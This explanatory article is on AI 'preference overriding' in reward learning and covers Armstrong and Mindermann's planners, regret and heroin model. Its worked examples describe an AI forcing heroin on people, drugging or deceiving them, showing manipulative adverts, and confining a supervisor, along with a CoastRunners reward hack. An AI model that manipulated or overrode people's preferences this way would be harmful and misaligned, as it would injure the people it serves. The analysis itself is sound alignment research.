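# Preference overriding in reward learning: when an AI's actions replace a human's preferences rather than satisfy them

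## Inferring what people want from what they do

Preference overriding is a failure that can occur when an AI system learns what a person wants from their behaviour. The system changes the person, for example by drugging or deceiving them, and then treats their changed behaviour as evidence of what they wanted. Mild cases may already exist. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, suggest that a machine-learning system may show people manipulative adverts, see them buy the product, and naively conclude that they really like it. The researchers count an AI's action as overriding when it leaves a person acting in a way that serves their own preferences badly. Defining this precisely requires some formal tools, most of which come from ordinary work on teaching machines what people want.

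### Why learn a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *reward function*, written R, gives each situation and action a number for how much the person wants it. Designers often write this function by hand, and it often captures their wishes poorly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a trained system never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. This does little harm in a game, but the same kind of mistake would matter much more in a system that drives cars or plans cities.

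Reward learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from people's behaviour or feedback. Suppose an AI orders lunch for Mara, who picks either soup or pizza at the canteen each day. The designer doesn't know how much she likes either, so the system observes what she eats and estimates a reward value for each dish.

Copying her choices would work well enough in the same canteen with the same two dishes. But if the canteen starts serving curry and sandwiches, a record of her choices between soup and pizza is not much use, while a reward function that scores dishes by warmth and price still applies. Armstrong and Mindermann list other reasons for inferring a reward function instead of copying: designers may want a system that does better than the person it learns from, or one whose model of the person they can read. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)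 recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the inference problem in 2000, wanted models of how humans and animals learn, as well as reward functions that would let an artificial agent behave successfully in a given domain. They also thought that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a full list of what to do in each situation.

This kind of inference is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and produces behaviour. Inferring reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related, usually that people act well, or nearly well, by their own standards. The system then looks for a reward function under which the behaviour makes sense. If Mara has soup every day, soup presumably scores higher than pizza.

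Ng and Russell's early method chose the reward function under which the person's behaviour beat every alternative by the widest margin. This works poorly for real people, who are inconsistent and care about things the designer left out of the model. Someone who usually chooses soup, for example, might have pizza one day because the soup queue is long. In 2006, Nathan Ratliff and colleagues changed the method to allow for behaviour that is slightly worse than the best. Most of the field later adopted a different assumption, under which people are expected to be inconsistent.

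### People who choose nearly well

The assumption is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. A noisily rational person usually picks the better option, and slips more often when the options are close. For a single choice, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives the rule as

P(a) ∝ exp(β × R(a))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and β, the rationality parameter, is zero or greater. When choices have later consequences, the action's long-run value replaces its immediate reward.

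Say soup is worth 0.5 to Mara and pizza is worth 0. With β = 2, the weight on soup is exp(1), about 2.72, and the weight on pizza is exp(0), which is 1. She picks soup with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%. That probability would be 50% with β = 0 and more than 99% with β = 10.

The system has to do this calculation in reverse, inferring Mara's preference from her choices. Suppose that in ten lunches she has soup seven times and pizza three times, and that the system is weighing two hypotheses, that soup is better by 0.5 or that pizza is better by 0.5. With β = 2, each soup lunch is 2.72 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, and each pizza lunch counts by the same factor the other way. The three pizza lunches cancel three of the soup lunches, and each of the four remaining soup lunches multiplies the odds by 2.72. If the system started out undecided, the odds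 are now about 55 to 1 that Mara prefers soup, which is about 98% confidence. A few pizza lunches no longer prevent the system from inferring her preference, and this is much of the rule's appeal.

Even if the rule is right, the lunches don't fully determine Mara's rewards or β. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities. β is also always multiplied by the difference in reward, so a gap of 0.5 with β = 2 gives the same 73% as a gap of 0.1 with β = 10. The lunches therefore can't show whether Mara cares a fair amount and chooses carelessly or cares very little and chooses carefully. Designers usually deal with this by fixing β in advance.

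Noisy rationality is still the standard assumption. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and the system infers a reward function from their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the usual set-up, which is Mara's two-option case with answers in place of meals. The more an answer's reward exceeds the other's, the more likely a person is to prefer it, and a single fixed β represents how noisy the feedback is overall.

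The weak point is that many human mistakes are systematic rather than random. Owain Evans and colleagues illustrated this in 2015 with simulated diners who walk around a small grid of vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut stores. Some are inconsistent over time, so they set out for one place but give in when they pass a doughnut store. Suppose Mara prefers soup, but the pizza counter is right by the door and she gives in seven days out of ten. The arithmetic above then puts the odds at 55 to 1 that she prefers pizza. More data makes the error worse, and after a hundred lunches at the same rate, the odds in favour of pizza are above 10^17 to 1.

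### Policies, planners and regret

Armstrong and Mindermann deal with this by separating what a person wants from how well they pursue it. Their setting is a Markov decision process without a reward function, which consists of a set of situations (states), a set of actions, a starting state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action.

A *policy*, π, gives the action that the person takes in every state. A reward function, R, gives every pair of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A *planner*, p, takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. The *rational planner*, p_r, returns the best policy for the reward function it receives. A planner for someone who always gives in at the door would return the policy "take the nearest meal" for every reward function.

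A planner and a reward function form a *compatible pair* if the planner, given that reward function, produces the policy the person follows, p(R) = π. Suppose Mara has soup for lunch every day. The rational planner and a reward function that favours soup are a compatible pair. But a planner that turns every reward function into "have soup" forms a compatible pair with any reward function, including one that favours pizza. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observing her behaviour cannot determine which compatible pair is the right one. With a noisy planner, compatibility is a matter of degree, measured by how probable the pair makes the lunches the system observed.

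The *value* of a policy is the total reward that it can expect to collect from the start, by the standard of some reward function R. Write V for the value of the policy that the person follows and V* for the value of the best policy available. Then

regret = V* − V

The word has a technical meaning here and does not refer to anyone feeling sorry. If soup is worth 0.5 and pizza 0, different planners give Mara the following results per lunch:

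| How Mara chooses | Share of soup | Value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Noisily, β = 2 | 73% | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| By coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always the nearest meal (pizza) | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |

Regret is relative to a reward function. If pizza were worth 0.5 to Mara and soup 0, the bottom row would have zero regret and the top row would have the most.

### What a policy covers

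A person's policy specifies what they would do in every situation, including ones that never happen. Mara's policy includes what she would order if the soup ran out, if someone lied to her about the soup, or if an AI slipped her a drug that makes her crave pizza.

The formalism can represent overriding because the policy includes how a person acts when someone manipulates or coerces them. Armstrong and Mindermann built it to describe rationality, then found that it could also describe manipulation. If the policy covered only ordinary lunches, it would have no entry for the drugged Mara, and nobody could use it to ask whether her pizza does her any good. Because the policy has both entries, one can hold a reward function fixed and compare how well her choices score on it with and without the drug.

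In this setting, a policy must give the same action whenever the person is in the same state. Mara acts differently at the same counter depending on whether she has been drugged, so the state has to include that fact. Armstrong and Mindermann do this by making two copies of every state, one marked 0 and one marked 1. The mark never changes during the episode and affects only how the person behaves. At the counter, Mara orders soup if the state is marked 0 and pizza if it is marked 1.

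They also assume that the AI knows the whole policy perfectly, including what it prescribes in situations that never arise. No real system knows a person that well, but the assumption favours the AI by removing every difficulty that comes from having too little data. Any mistakes the AI still makes about Mara therefore come from how it interprets her behaviour, and watching her for longer would not correct them.

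### Where the idea came from

Armstrong had already described a related problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). An agent that learns its values over time also acts on the values it has now, which gives it a motive to manipulate the process that will select its later ones.

The version that concerns human preferences dates from September 2016, when Armstrong (2016) posted *Heroin model* on the forum LessWrong. The post gives a small formal example, written after a conversation showed that people were not following the argument about AIs manipulating what they learn. The AI in the example treats a person's preferences as a historical fact that it cannot influence, but ends up changing them anyway. The post already contains something like a planner, a map (called μ) from possible preferences to behaviour.

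Three more of Armstrong's posts followed in October 2017. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017) set out planners and compatible pairs. *Rationality and overriding human preferences* (2017) brought overriding into the same framework. An earlier model had used a separate yes-or-no variable to track whether the AI had overridden the person. Armstrong found this clunky, partly because it left no room for degrees, and saw that regret could track overriding without it. *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* (2017) restated the idea in the notation of planners and reward functions. Despite its title, it warns that the model can describe overriding but cannot show that it is happening.

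The joint manuscript with Mindermann is dated 3 January 2018, and the published version appeared that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the paper is about the impossibility of inferring preferences from behaviour. The introduction mentions overriding, and appendix B discusses it separately. The 0-or-1 mark in that appendix has a narrower role than the earlier clunky variable, since it records only whether the AI intervened. Whether the intervention overrode Mara's preferences depends on which planner and reward function one takes to be hers.

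## How an imposed change can be mistaken for a preference

An AI that assumes the wrong planner can predict a person's behaviour perfectly and still harm them. Armstrong's *Heroin model* shows how this happens in an example small enough to work through by hand.

The example targets cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI works towards a person's reward function without knowing what it is, and treats the person's actions as evidence about it. Such an AI gains nothing from the evidence itself, so it seems to have no reason to tamper with the person. In *CIRL Wireheading*, Tom Everitt (posting as tom4everitt, 2017) recalls that some people therefore expected CIRL to avoid wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal instead of earning the reward.

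### Twenty-five possible reward functions

The AI in the model can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person then strongly seeks out heroin, seeks it out, stays indifferent, avoids it, or strongly avoids it. These actions themselves bring the person almost no reward, and matter only because they reveal what the person wants. The AI doesn't know at first that the person will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on them and will moderately avoid it otherwise.

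A *branch* is the course of events that follows from one of the AI's choices. The AI considers reward functions that can differ between the two branches. For example, R(++, −) is the reward function of a person who strongly wants heroin if the AI has forced it on them, and mildly prefers to avoid it if the AI hasn't. Each branch has five possible attitudes, so there are 25 reward functions. Five are simple, with the same attitude in both branches, and the other 20 are compound.

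The scores run from −2 to 2. Someone who strongly wants heroin scores 2 if they get it and −2 if they go without, and someone who mildly wants to avoid it scores −1 if they get it and 1 if they don't. Four of the 25 look like this:

| Reward function | If the AI forces heroin | If the AI refrains |
|---|---|---|
| R(−−, −−): strongly dislikes heroin | −2 | 2 |
| R(−, −): mildly dislikes heroin | −1 | 1 |
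| R(++, ++): strongly likes heroin | 2 | −2 |
| R(++, −): strongly likes it if forced, mildly dislikes it if not | 2 | 1 |

The AI also assumes that the person is rational, so each reward function predicts exactly one behaviour in each branch. A person with R(++, −) will strongly seek heroin after the AI forces it on them, and will mildly avoid it if left alone.

### The AI learns how people behave

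Armstrong gives the AI sensible starting beliefs. It considers simple reward functions more likely than compound ones and has a vague idea that people think heroin is bad, so it assigns a 45% probability to strong dislike and 45% to mild dislike. Even if the remaining 10% all went to love of heroin, forcing heroin on someone would have an expected score of −1.15 and refraining would have 1.15, so the AI refrains.

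To follow a single compound function through the calculation, the last 10% needs dividing up. Suppose that each of the three other simple functions gets 3% and each of the 20 compound ones gets 0.05%. The compound functions cancel out in the average, and the expected score of forcing heroin is

0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.03 × (0 + 1 + 2) = −1.26

Refraining scores 1.26. At this point the AI gives R(++, −) a chance of one in 2,000.

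In the post, the AI then learns everything about human behaviour at once, before it has to decide. It could read about addiction instead of injecting anyone. Splitting the lesson into two steps shows which piece of knowledge causes the harm.

Suppose the AI first learns only that people who are left alone moderately avoid heroin. This leaves only the five reward functions with a "−" on the right: plain mild dislike, which started at a probability of 45%, and four compound functions, which started at 0.05% each. The AI is then more than 99% sure that the person mildly dislikes heroin, and it refrains with good reason.

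The AI then learns that people strongly seek heroin after someone has forced it on them. The reward function for plain mild dislike predicted that they would keep avoiding heroin, so the AI has to discard that function. Only R(++, −) predicts both the avoidance beforehand and the seeking afterwards. Its probability rises from one in 2,000 at the start to certainty, so the AI forces heroin on people.

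| What the AI knows | Score for forcing | Score for refraining | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its starting beliefs | −1.26 | 1.26 | Refrains |
| How people act if left alone | −0.99 | 1.00 | Refrains |
| Also how people act after forced heroin | 2.00 | 1.00 | Forces heroin |

### Why better prediction makes its behaviour worse

Everything the AI learned was true, but it made a mistake in inferring reward from behaviour. An AI that assumes people are perfectly rational can explain a change in their behaviour only through their reward function, so it treats every fact about how heroin affects people as a fact about what they want. The AI's starting beliefs protected the person until it gained accurate knowledge of addiction.

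More observation wouldn't help, because R(++, −) already predicts the person's behaviour without error. Armstrong summarises the problem in the comments on *Heroin model* as "you can't derive a wants from a did". If the AI had only the five simple functions, none would fit someone who avoids heroin on one branch and seeks it on the other, and that misfit might prompt a designer to reconsider the assumption of rationality. Adding the compound functions removes the misfit.

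Leaving compound reward functions out isn't a good solution either, because people do have preferences that depend on circumstances. One commenter imagines a drug whose only effect is to cure its own severe withdrawal symptoms. Taking it once has no benefit, but anyone who has taken it is better off continuing. It would be sensible to avoid the drug before exposure and seek it afterwards, and a compound reward function correctly describes a person who does this.

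Telling the AI not to manipulate people, which is roughly what another commenter suggested, would not be enough either. The AI believes that R(++, −) was true of the person all along, so it doesn't regard the injection as manipulation. In its view, the injection only moves the person to the branch where they do best according to that function. If forced heroin in fact overwrites what people want, then the AI is changing someone's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. An instruction against changing preferences would still have no effect, because the AI's model contains no change of preference.

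### The same facts under a different planner

Armstrong alternatively assumes that forcing heroin on people makes them seek more of it, whatever they wanted before. In this model, called a *forced planner* (p_f), the person acts rationally unless the AI intervenes, after which they behave in one fixed way regardless of their reward function.

*Heroin model* states formally that, under the forced planner, a person strongly seeks heroin after the injection with probability 1, whatever their reward function. Evidence can only shift the AI's beliefs if some hypotheses predict it better than others. All 25 hypotheses here predict this behavior equally well, so learning about addiction doesn't help the AI infer what the person wants. The AI can rely only on what it knows about people who are left alone (the middle row of the table above), and it refrains from giving the injection.

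The score of −0.99 for forced heroin comes from the AI's starting belief that someone who avoids heroin in ordinary life almost certainly dislikes it in general. The forced planner only stops the AI from counting the craving as evidence that the person likes heroin.

Suppose the AI tries to work out which planner is right, starting undecided between the rational planner and the forced one. With the numbers used here, the evidence would favour the forced planner by about 900 to 1, because the rational planner can only explain the behaviour with a reward function that had a one-in-2,000 chance. That advantage depends entirely on the numbers someone chose at the start. If the AI had begun by giving the forced planner a one-in-a-million chance, it would have ended up favouring the rational planner and forcing the heroin. As with Mara's soup, behaviour alone can't settle which planner is right,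 though Armstrong's post leaves open whether sensible rules for updating a spread of possible planners might help.

### Comparing one branch with the other

The scores of 2 and 1 used in the example so far are assumptions. A commenter on *Heroin model* pointed out that nothing in the person's behaviour supports comparing them.

The person doesn't decide whether the AI gives them heroin, only what to do afterwards. Their behaviour can therefore show what they prefer within each branch, but not which branch they would rather be in. Subtracting 1,000 from every reward on the forced branch of R(++, −) doesn't change the person's behaviour, because every option after the injection gets worse by the same amount. But forcing heroin now scores −998 and refraining still scores 1, so the AI refrains.

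Mara's lunches left a similar gap, but a harmless one, since adding the same amount to soup and pizza doesn't affect which of them an AI should order for her. In the heroin model there are two such amounts, one for each branch, and they needn't be equal. Write c_F for the amount added to everything on the forced branch and c_N for the amount added on the other. Neither has any effect on what the person does. The AI's decision depends on

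(2 + c_F) − (1 + c_N)

and it can come out either way. The same is true if the person is only noisily rational.

The commenter concluded that the model leaves the AI's behaviour undefined. Whether the AI forces heroin on someone depends on which of the equally good explanations its starting beliefs favour. Armstrong's 25 reward functions give a definite answer only because none of them has 1,000 subtracted on one side.

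Armstrong agreed that there was a problem, but replied that it affects any comparison of reward functions, because they must first be normalised, or put on a common scale. A method for normalising separate reward functions might also work for the two branches of a compound one. Armstrong still held that, within a compound function, the AI picks the branch whose reward is easier to satisfy.

Some natural ways of normalising would restore the AI's incentive to change what people want. Suppose the AI scores each branch by how close the person gets to the best outcome they can imagine on that branch. Someone who cares about art and meaning may get only a small part of what they want, whereas someone who wants nothing but heroin can get nearly all of it. An AI that used this scale would have good reason to turn people into addicts. A different scale would give a different answer, and the person's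 behaviour doesn't determine which scale to use.

Armstrong's other defence was that the model was originally about reward signals, with the AI judging the size of a reward from what the person does next. Desperate searching for heroin would then be evidence of high reward on the heroin branch. The commenter asked why it shouldn't instead be evidence of very low reward when the person goes without the drug, and Armstrong conceded that this was a good point.

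Suppose a drug only cures its own withdrawal, and a user gets 0 with it and −2 without it. They will seek it as hard as someone who gets 2 with a drug and 0 without it, because how hard a person searches depends on the gap between having the drug and not having it, which is 2 in both cases. But someone who would otherwise have been at 0 gains nothing from the first dose of the withdrawal drug and risks a loss. How hard a person seeks a drug therefore doesn't show how well off they are overall.

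### Whether the person tries to bring it about

The commenter also proposed a way to infer the person's preference from their behavior. Suppose that some event, X, happens whenever the AI gives heroin, and that the person has some influence over X. A rational person who is better off on the heroin branch will try to make X happen. If the heroin branch is 1,000 points worse, they will try to prevent X. If they do neither, the AI should conclude that the branches are about equally good, and it then has no reason to interfere with X.

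This is an improvement because it requires the comparison that the original model leaves out. In that model, the person cannot accept or refuse the injection. If they could, the AI would learn a great deal from most people's struggles.

However, the test requires the person to know what is happening. If an AI slipped the drug into Mara's soup, she wouldn't try to stop it, and the AI would record that she didn't mind. Even then, the drugged branch itself would give the AI no motive to drug her. But an AI that is merely indifferent would drug her for any small side benefit, such as a cheaper lunch order.

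What the AI infers also depends on when the person gets to choose. tom4everitt describes an AI with a human supervisor and two states. The AI can move to either state or let the supervisor decide. In the first state, both of the supervisor's actions have the same effect, so neither reveals which state they prefer. In the second state, the supervisor tries to leave, but the AI's faulty sensors show them choosing to stay. The AI doesn't know the sensors are faulty, so its best explanation is that the supervisor prefers the second state. After an initial period of learning, it keeps itself and the supervisor there permanently.

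Everitt's example involves faulty sensors and a rational supervisor. In the comments, Armstrong suggested that an irrational human would make a better example, and Everitt agreed that drugs or propaganda could be modelled similarly. In that version, the supervisor really does choose to stay, because they are drugged in the second state. The AI has evidence comparing the two states, but all of it comes from the person after the change. Someone who could refuse beforehand would supply the missing evidence.

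The same discussion raised two ways of containing the problem, but both are limited. A reader asked what would happen if the AI could take only the actions available to the supervisor. Everitt replied that the AI only needs to be able to force a stay in the second state, not to move there, since it might get there by chance. The post suggests that an AI could wait for several independent sources of evidence before trusting its estimate of how good a state is. This might help somewhat, but one could build a similar example with a cluster of corrupted states that all agree with one another.

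### How much of the argument survives

The objection about branches defeats the claim that an AI of this kind will force heroin on people, because whether it does depends on how it compares the branches, and the model includes no justification for its method of comparison. The objection doesn't defeat the point about misreading. A compound reward function can still explain an imposed craving as a preference the person had all along. It fits the behaviour perfectly, and further observation won't expose the error.

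The objection isn't very reassuring. An actual system has to choose, so it will end up with some scale for comparing the branches, whether or not the designer thought about it. If that scale gives higher scores to intense demand, a branch in which the person has a craving will score well.

The two sides never agreed on how to describe the danger. The commenter objected to the phrase "easier to satisfy", since an addict might want twice as much heroin as the AI could supply and would then be harder to satisfy than before. The commenter also thought the phrase suggested an AI that makes people want something already true, such as the speed of light exceeding 100 metres per second, and nothing in the model leads to that. Armstrong thought the process would lead to a similar result. Once the person was addicted, the AI could ask whether their true reward function was some function r, and offer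 heroin for a yes. A fully rational person wouldn't misdescribe everything they care about for one dose, so an AI that assumed rationality would have to believe the answer, and could get the person to confirm any r it chose. The thread contains no precise version of this argument. The commenter predicted that one would have a visible flaw, probably because r and r − 1,000 are indistinguishable, but admitted that it was hard to be sure without the mathematics.

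### The same structure with a sock

Another comment on *Heroin model* replaces the heroin with a sock. The AI gives a single sock to someone who had shown no interest in socks, and the person goes looking for another. This is formally the same as the heroin case, because the AI's action causes a strong new demand and a compound reward function explains it. But here the compound function is correct. People have little use for one more sock unless they already own its match, and nobody would say that the gift had overwritten their preferences.

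If a designer alarmed by the heroin case applied the forced planner everywhere, the AI would wrongly treat a person's search for a second sock as a fixed reaction, not as evidence of what the person wants. It would never learn to hand over the pair, or learn from anything else people do in response to its help.

The problem of comparing branches also applies to socks. Someone who is given one sock and searches for the second may be pleased to be halfway to a pair, or may just be annoyed at having an odd one. The search shows that they would like the other sock now, but not that they are glad to have been given the first.

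## Overriding defined as regret

The heroin model of 2016 doesn't distinguish the sock from the heroin, because it doesn't measure how badly an imposed change serves the person. Armstrong introduced such a measure in October 2017, with an example in which the AI and the person each have two options.

### A feast or more heroin

An AI can secretly inject someone with heroin or leave them alone. If the AI leaves them alone, they choose an enormous feast. If it injects them, they choose more heroin, although the feast is still there for them to take. Write I for injecting, ¬I for not injecting, H for heroin and F for the feast. The person's policy is then

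π(I) = H and π(¬I) = F

Armstrong considers three reward functions that might be the person's own. The pleasure reward, R_p, measures how pleasant an option feels. The enjoyment reward, R_e, counts only pleasure that people would generally endorse as genuine. Heroin scores higher than the feast on R_p but lower on R_e. The *twisted reward*, R_t, equals R_p if the AI injects the person with heroin and R_e if it doesn't.

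| Reward function | Heroin, after injection | Feast, after injection | Heroin, no injection | Feast, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure, R_p | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Enjoyment, R_e | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Twisted, R_t | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |

The planners are again the rational planner, p_r, and the forced planner, p_f, which here always returns heroin after an injection. Combined with the three reward functions, they make six pairs, three of which match what the person does.

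| Pair | Predicts after injection | Predicts otherwise | Compatible? | Account of the injection | Better action for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p_r, R_p) | Heroin | Heroin | No | – | – |
| (p_f, R_p) | Heroin | Heroin | No | – | – |
| (p_r, R_e) | Feast | Feast | No | – | – |
| (p_r, R_t) | Heroin | Feast | Yes | The person rationally takes what they now want | Inject (1 against 1/2) |
| (p_f, R_t) | Heroin | Feast | Yes | The injection forces the person to take heroin, which happens to be best for them | Inject (1 against 1/2) |
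| (p_f, R_e) | Heroin | Feast | Yes | The injection forces the person to take heroin, which serves them badly | Don't inject (1/2 against 0) |

The middle compatible pair is odd but useful. It describes someone whom the injection has robbed of all choice, and who loses nothing by it, because the one thing they can still do is the thing that scores best. Armstrong's definition doesn't count this as overriding. Given a compatible pair, an AI's action A overrides the person's reward function if their behaviour after A is badly suited to maximising that function. The measure is the regret on the branch that follows A:

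V*(R | A) − V(R | A)

This is the earlier formula for regret, applied only to what happens after A. Under the last pair in the table, the injected person could have had a feast worth 1/2 but takes heroin worth 0, so the regret is 1/2. The regret is 0 under the two pairs with the twisted reward, and under all three pairs if the AI leaves the person alone.

### The general construction

Armstrong and Mindermann extended this from a single meal to a whole life. As described earlier, every state has two copies, marked 0 and 1. The AI acts once, at the start. If it chooses 0, the person follows their ordinary policy. If it chooses 1, it also chooses any reward function R^a, and the person then follows the policy that is best for R^a. The person's full policy is therefore their ordinary one on the states marked 0 and the imposed one on the states marked 1.

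The imposed policy is perfectly rational for R^a, so a person the AI has overridden in this construction pursues the AI's chosen goal as well as anyone could. The construction sets no limit on what that goal can be, and the researchers say there is no theoretical limit on how successful an AI could be at manipulating what people do.

The same three pairs appear again. The ordinary reward function R ignores the mark, and the twisted one equals R on states marked 0 and R^a on states marked 1. The rational planner with R fails because it predicts the same behavior in both copies. The rational planner with the twisted reward fits, and so does the forced planner (p_0 in the paper) with either reward function. Under Definition 11, which covers the general case, given a compatible pair (p, R), the AI's action overrides the human reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their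 policy leads to high regret for R.

Suppose soup is worth 0.5 to Mara and pizza 0, but the AI makes her pursue pizza. She follows the pizza policy perfectly and loses 0.5 per lunch. If R^a instead favoured soup and a seat by the window, she would lose almost nothing.

Mara's planner p and reward function R don't change when the AI intervenes. The planner already included the fact that she would order pizza if drugged, so the pair (p, R) still predicts her behaviour correctly. The overriding shows up as a mismatch between the behaviour the pair predicts and the behaviour that would maximise R. An AI that knew the right pair could therefore work out in advance that the drug would override her preferences, without having to watch for a change in them.

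The definition is also only as accurate as the pair it uses. If someone's preferences depended on the AI's action, the formalism would assign them a twisted reward, and the regret would be zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that regret can separate informative adverts from manipulative ones. This works when the manipulative advert sells something the buyer has no use for. But a manipulative advert for a coat that happens to suit the buyer perfectly produces no regret either. The definition identifies bad results for the person, which can also have causes other than manipulation.

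### Regret on a branch and regret across branches

The paper's formula for regret isn't the one that Armstrong first gave. It compares the AI's possible actions with each other. Write V(a) for the value that the person actually obtains after the AI's action a. The regret of a is

max over b of [V(b) − V(a)]

where b ranges over everything the AI could have done. Armstrong's version asks how far the person falls short of their own best policy on the branch where they find themselves. The paper's version asks how far the AI's choice falls short of the AI's best choice.

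The two agree on the injection. Under the enjoyment reward, the person gets 0 on the injected branch but could have had 1/2 there. The AI secures them 0, though it could have secured them 1/2 by leaving them alone.

As a third option, the AI can leave the person's mind alone but cancel the feast. The best thing available is then a sandwich worth 1/10, which the person eats. The table shows each case's score under both formulas.

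| Reward function taken as true | AI's action | Regret on the branch | Regret across the AI's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Inject | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Enjoyment | Leave alone | 0 | 0 |
| Enjoyment | Cancel the feast | 0 | 2/5 |
| Twisted | Inject | 0 | 0 |
| Twisted | Leave alone | 0 | 1/2 |

Subtracting one formula from the other shows where the gaps come from. V(a) drops out, and what remains is

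max over b of V(b) − V*(a)

This is the best the AI could have secured for the person, minus the best the person could have secured for themselves after action a. The two quantities are equal in the paper's construction, because the mark changes only behaviour, so the same opportunities exist in both copies, and the paper assumes that the person makes the most of them if left alone. Cancelling the feast breaks the equality by removing an opportunity, while the twisted reward does so by making one branch more rewarding than the other.

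The branch formula is the better measure of overriding. Someone whose feast the AI has cancelled is worse off, but they still choose among the remaining options according to their own preferences. The paper's formula measures how well the AI serves the person, so it counts deprivation and overriding together. Its strangest result is in the bottom row of the table. If the twisted reward is the true one, leaving the person alone fails to serve them, so under the formula an AI that refuses to inject anyone has overridden them.

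Armstrong seems to have used both ideas from the beginning. He gives the maximum regret as 1/2 under each of the three compatible pairs. The branch formula always gives 0 under the twisted reward, so his 1/2 there can only come from comparing the AI's actions. But Definition 11 describes a situation in which the person's policy does badly, which fits the branch formula more naturally, even though the paper states the definition just after the other formula.

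Another reason to prefer the branch formula is that arbitrary constants don't affect it. Subtracting 1,000 from every reward on a branch lowers both of the formula's terms by 1,000, so their difference stays the same. The paper's formula has the same problem with arbitrary constants as the heroin model, because it compares values on different branches.

A drawback of the branch formula is that it doesn't measure how good the branch is. An AI could steer someone into a life in which every option is miserable, and if they made the best of it, the regret would be zero. A designer who wanted an AI to avoid both overriding and deprivation would need to check for each separately.

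### How much regret is high

Definition 11 refers to high regret but gives no threshold. A threshold would be hard to set because the size of a regret depends on the units of the reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that if every reward is multiplied by ten, a policy with a regret of 1 now has a regret of 10, although the best policy is the same. Dividing regret by V* removes the dependence on units, but the result still changes when a constant is added to every reward. In the feast example, the injected person loses 1/2 out of a possible 1/2, or 100%. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change what they want, but they then lose 1/2 out of 3/2, or 33%.

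The remedy proposed there is *proportional regret*, the share of the attainable value that a policy loses. One divides the regret by the distance between the best and the worst that the person could have done:

(V* − V) / (V* − V_worst)

Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them no longer changes the score. The injected person scores 1, the maximum, on either scale. If the person really wanted the opposite of what R_e describes, the score would be 0.

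Proportional regret makes cases comparable by ignoring how much is at stake. If tea and coffee are the only options, tricking someone who slightly prefers tea into drinking coffee also scores 1. A threshold on proportional regret would flag both this prank and the heroin case. To rank one above the other, a designer would again need a common scale for how much things matter.

### Lost rationality or lost preferences

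Armstrong anticipates the objection that the injected person may still have the enjoyment reward and simply pursue it badly, in which case the AI has damaged their rationality rather than overridden their preferences.

He replies that the two descriptions are closely related. Behaviour that is badly suited to one reward function is better suited to some other, so the AI has in effect forced the person to maximise that other function. In the paper's construction this is literally true, because the AI picks R^a and the person then pursues it with perfect skill. The person can plan, save money and keep appointments, all for a goal that isn't theirs. Calling this a loss of rationality would be misleading, because the only thing wrong with their planning is its goal.

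The reply is much weaker outside that construction. Any behaviour suits some reward function, if only one that rewards the person for whatever they do. Suppose an AI gets Mara drunk and she keeps picking up the wrong tray. The AI has made her worse at getting soup, and nobody would say it had given her a new goal, even though some contrived reward function favours exactly her pattern of trays. Regret doesn't distinguish this case from the pizza drug, so the objection does count against using regret by itself.

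### Would the behaviour change if the preferences did?

Armstrong mentions a second measure that does distinguish incompetence from overriding, which is whether the planner's output is sensitive to the reward function after the AI's action. An incompetent person would behave quite differently if they wanted something else, although they would never do it very well. Someone whose reward function the AI has overridden would behave the same way whatever they wanted.

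Suppose clumsy Mara takes the tray next to the right one on one day in five. She gets soup on 80% of days, and her regret is 0.1 per lunch. If she preferred pizza, she would get pizza on 80% of days. Her lunch still depends on her preference, so the test classes her as incompetent, even if an AI caused the clumsiness. The pizza drug is different because she would order pizza under any reward function. But if Mara took the wrong tray half the time, she would get soup and pizza equally often under either preference, and the test could no longer distinguish her clumsiness from an override.

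The test is best read as a comparison. The AI's action counts as overriding only if it makes the person's behavior insensitive to their preferences when it would otherwise have been sensitive to them. Someone who gets a puff of air in the eye blinks whatever they would like to do, so without this condition the test would class everyone as overridden whenever they blink. Blinking doesn't meet the condition because it is equally insensitive to preferences whatever the AI does.

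Psychologists have long used a laboratory version of the same idea to tell habits from deliberate action. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenters then paired that reward with a drug that causes nausea. Animals with only moderate training pressed less afterwards. Making the reward unpleasant shouldn't affect a reflex, so these animals were still acting for the sake of the reward.

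Experiments with people show how easily this can go wrong. In several of them, participants learned to press keys for two kinds of food, ate one kind until they were supposedly sick of it, and often went on pressing for it. Some researchers concluded that the participants had formed habits after a single day of training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with money, so that one of the two outcomes came to mean a loss, and analysed results from 107 students. Most students changed what they did. The change in value tended to have been less effective for those who didn't.

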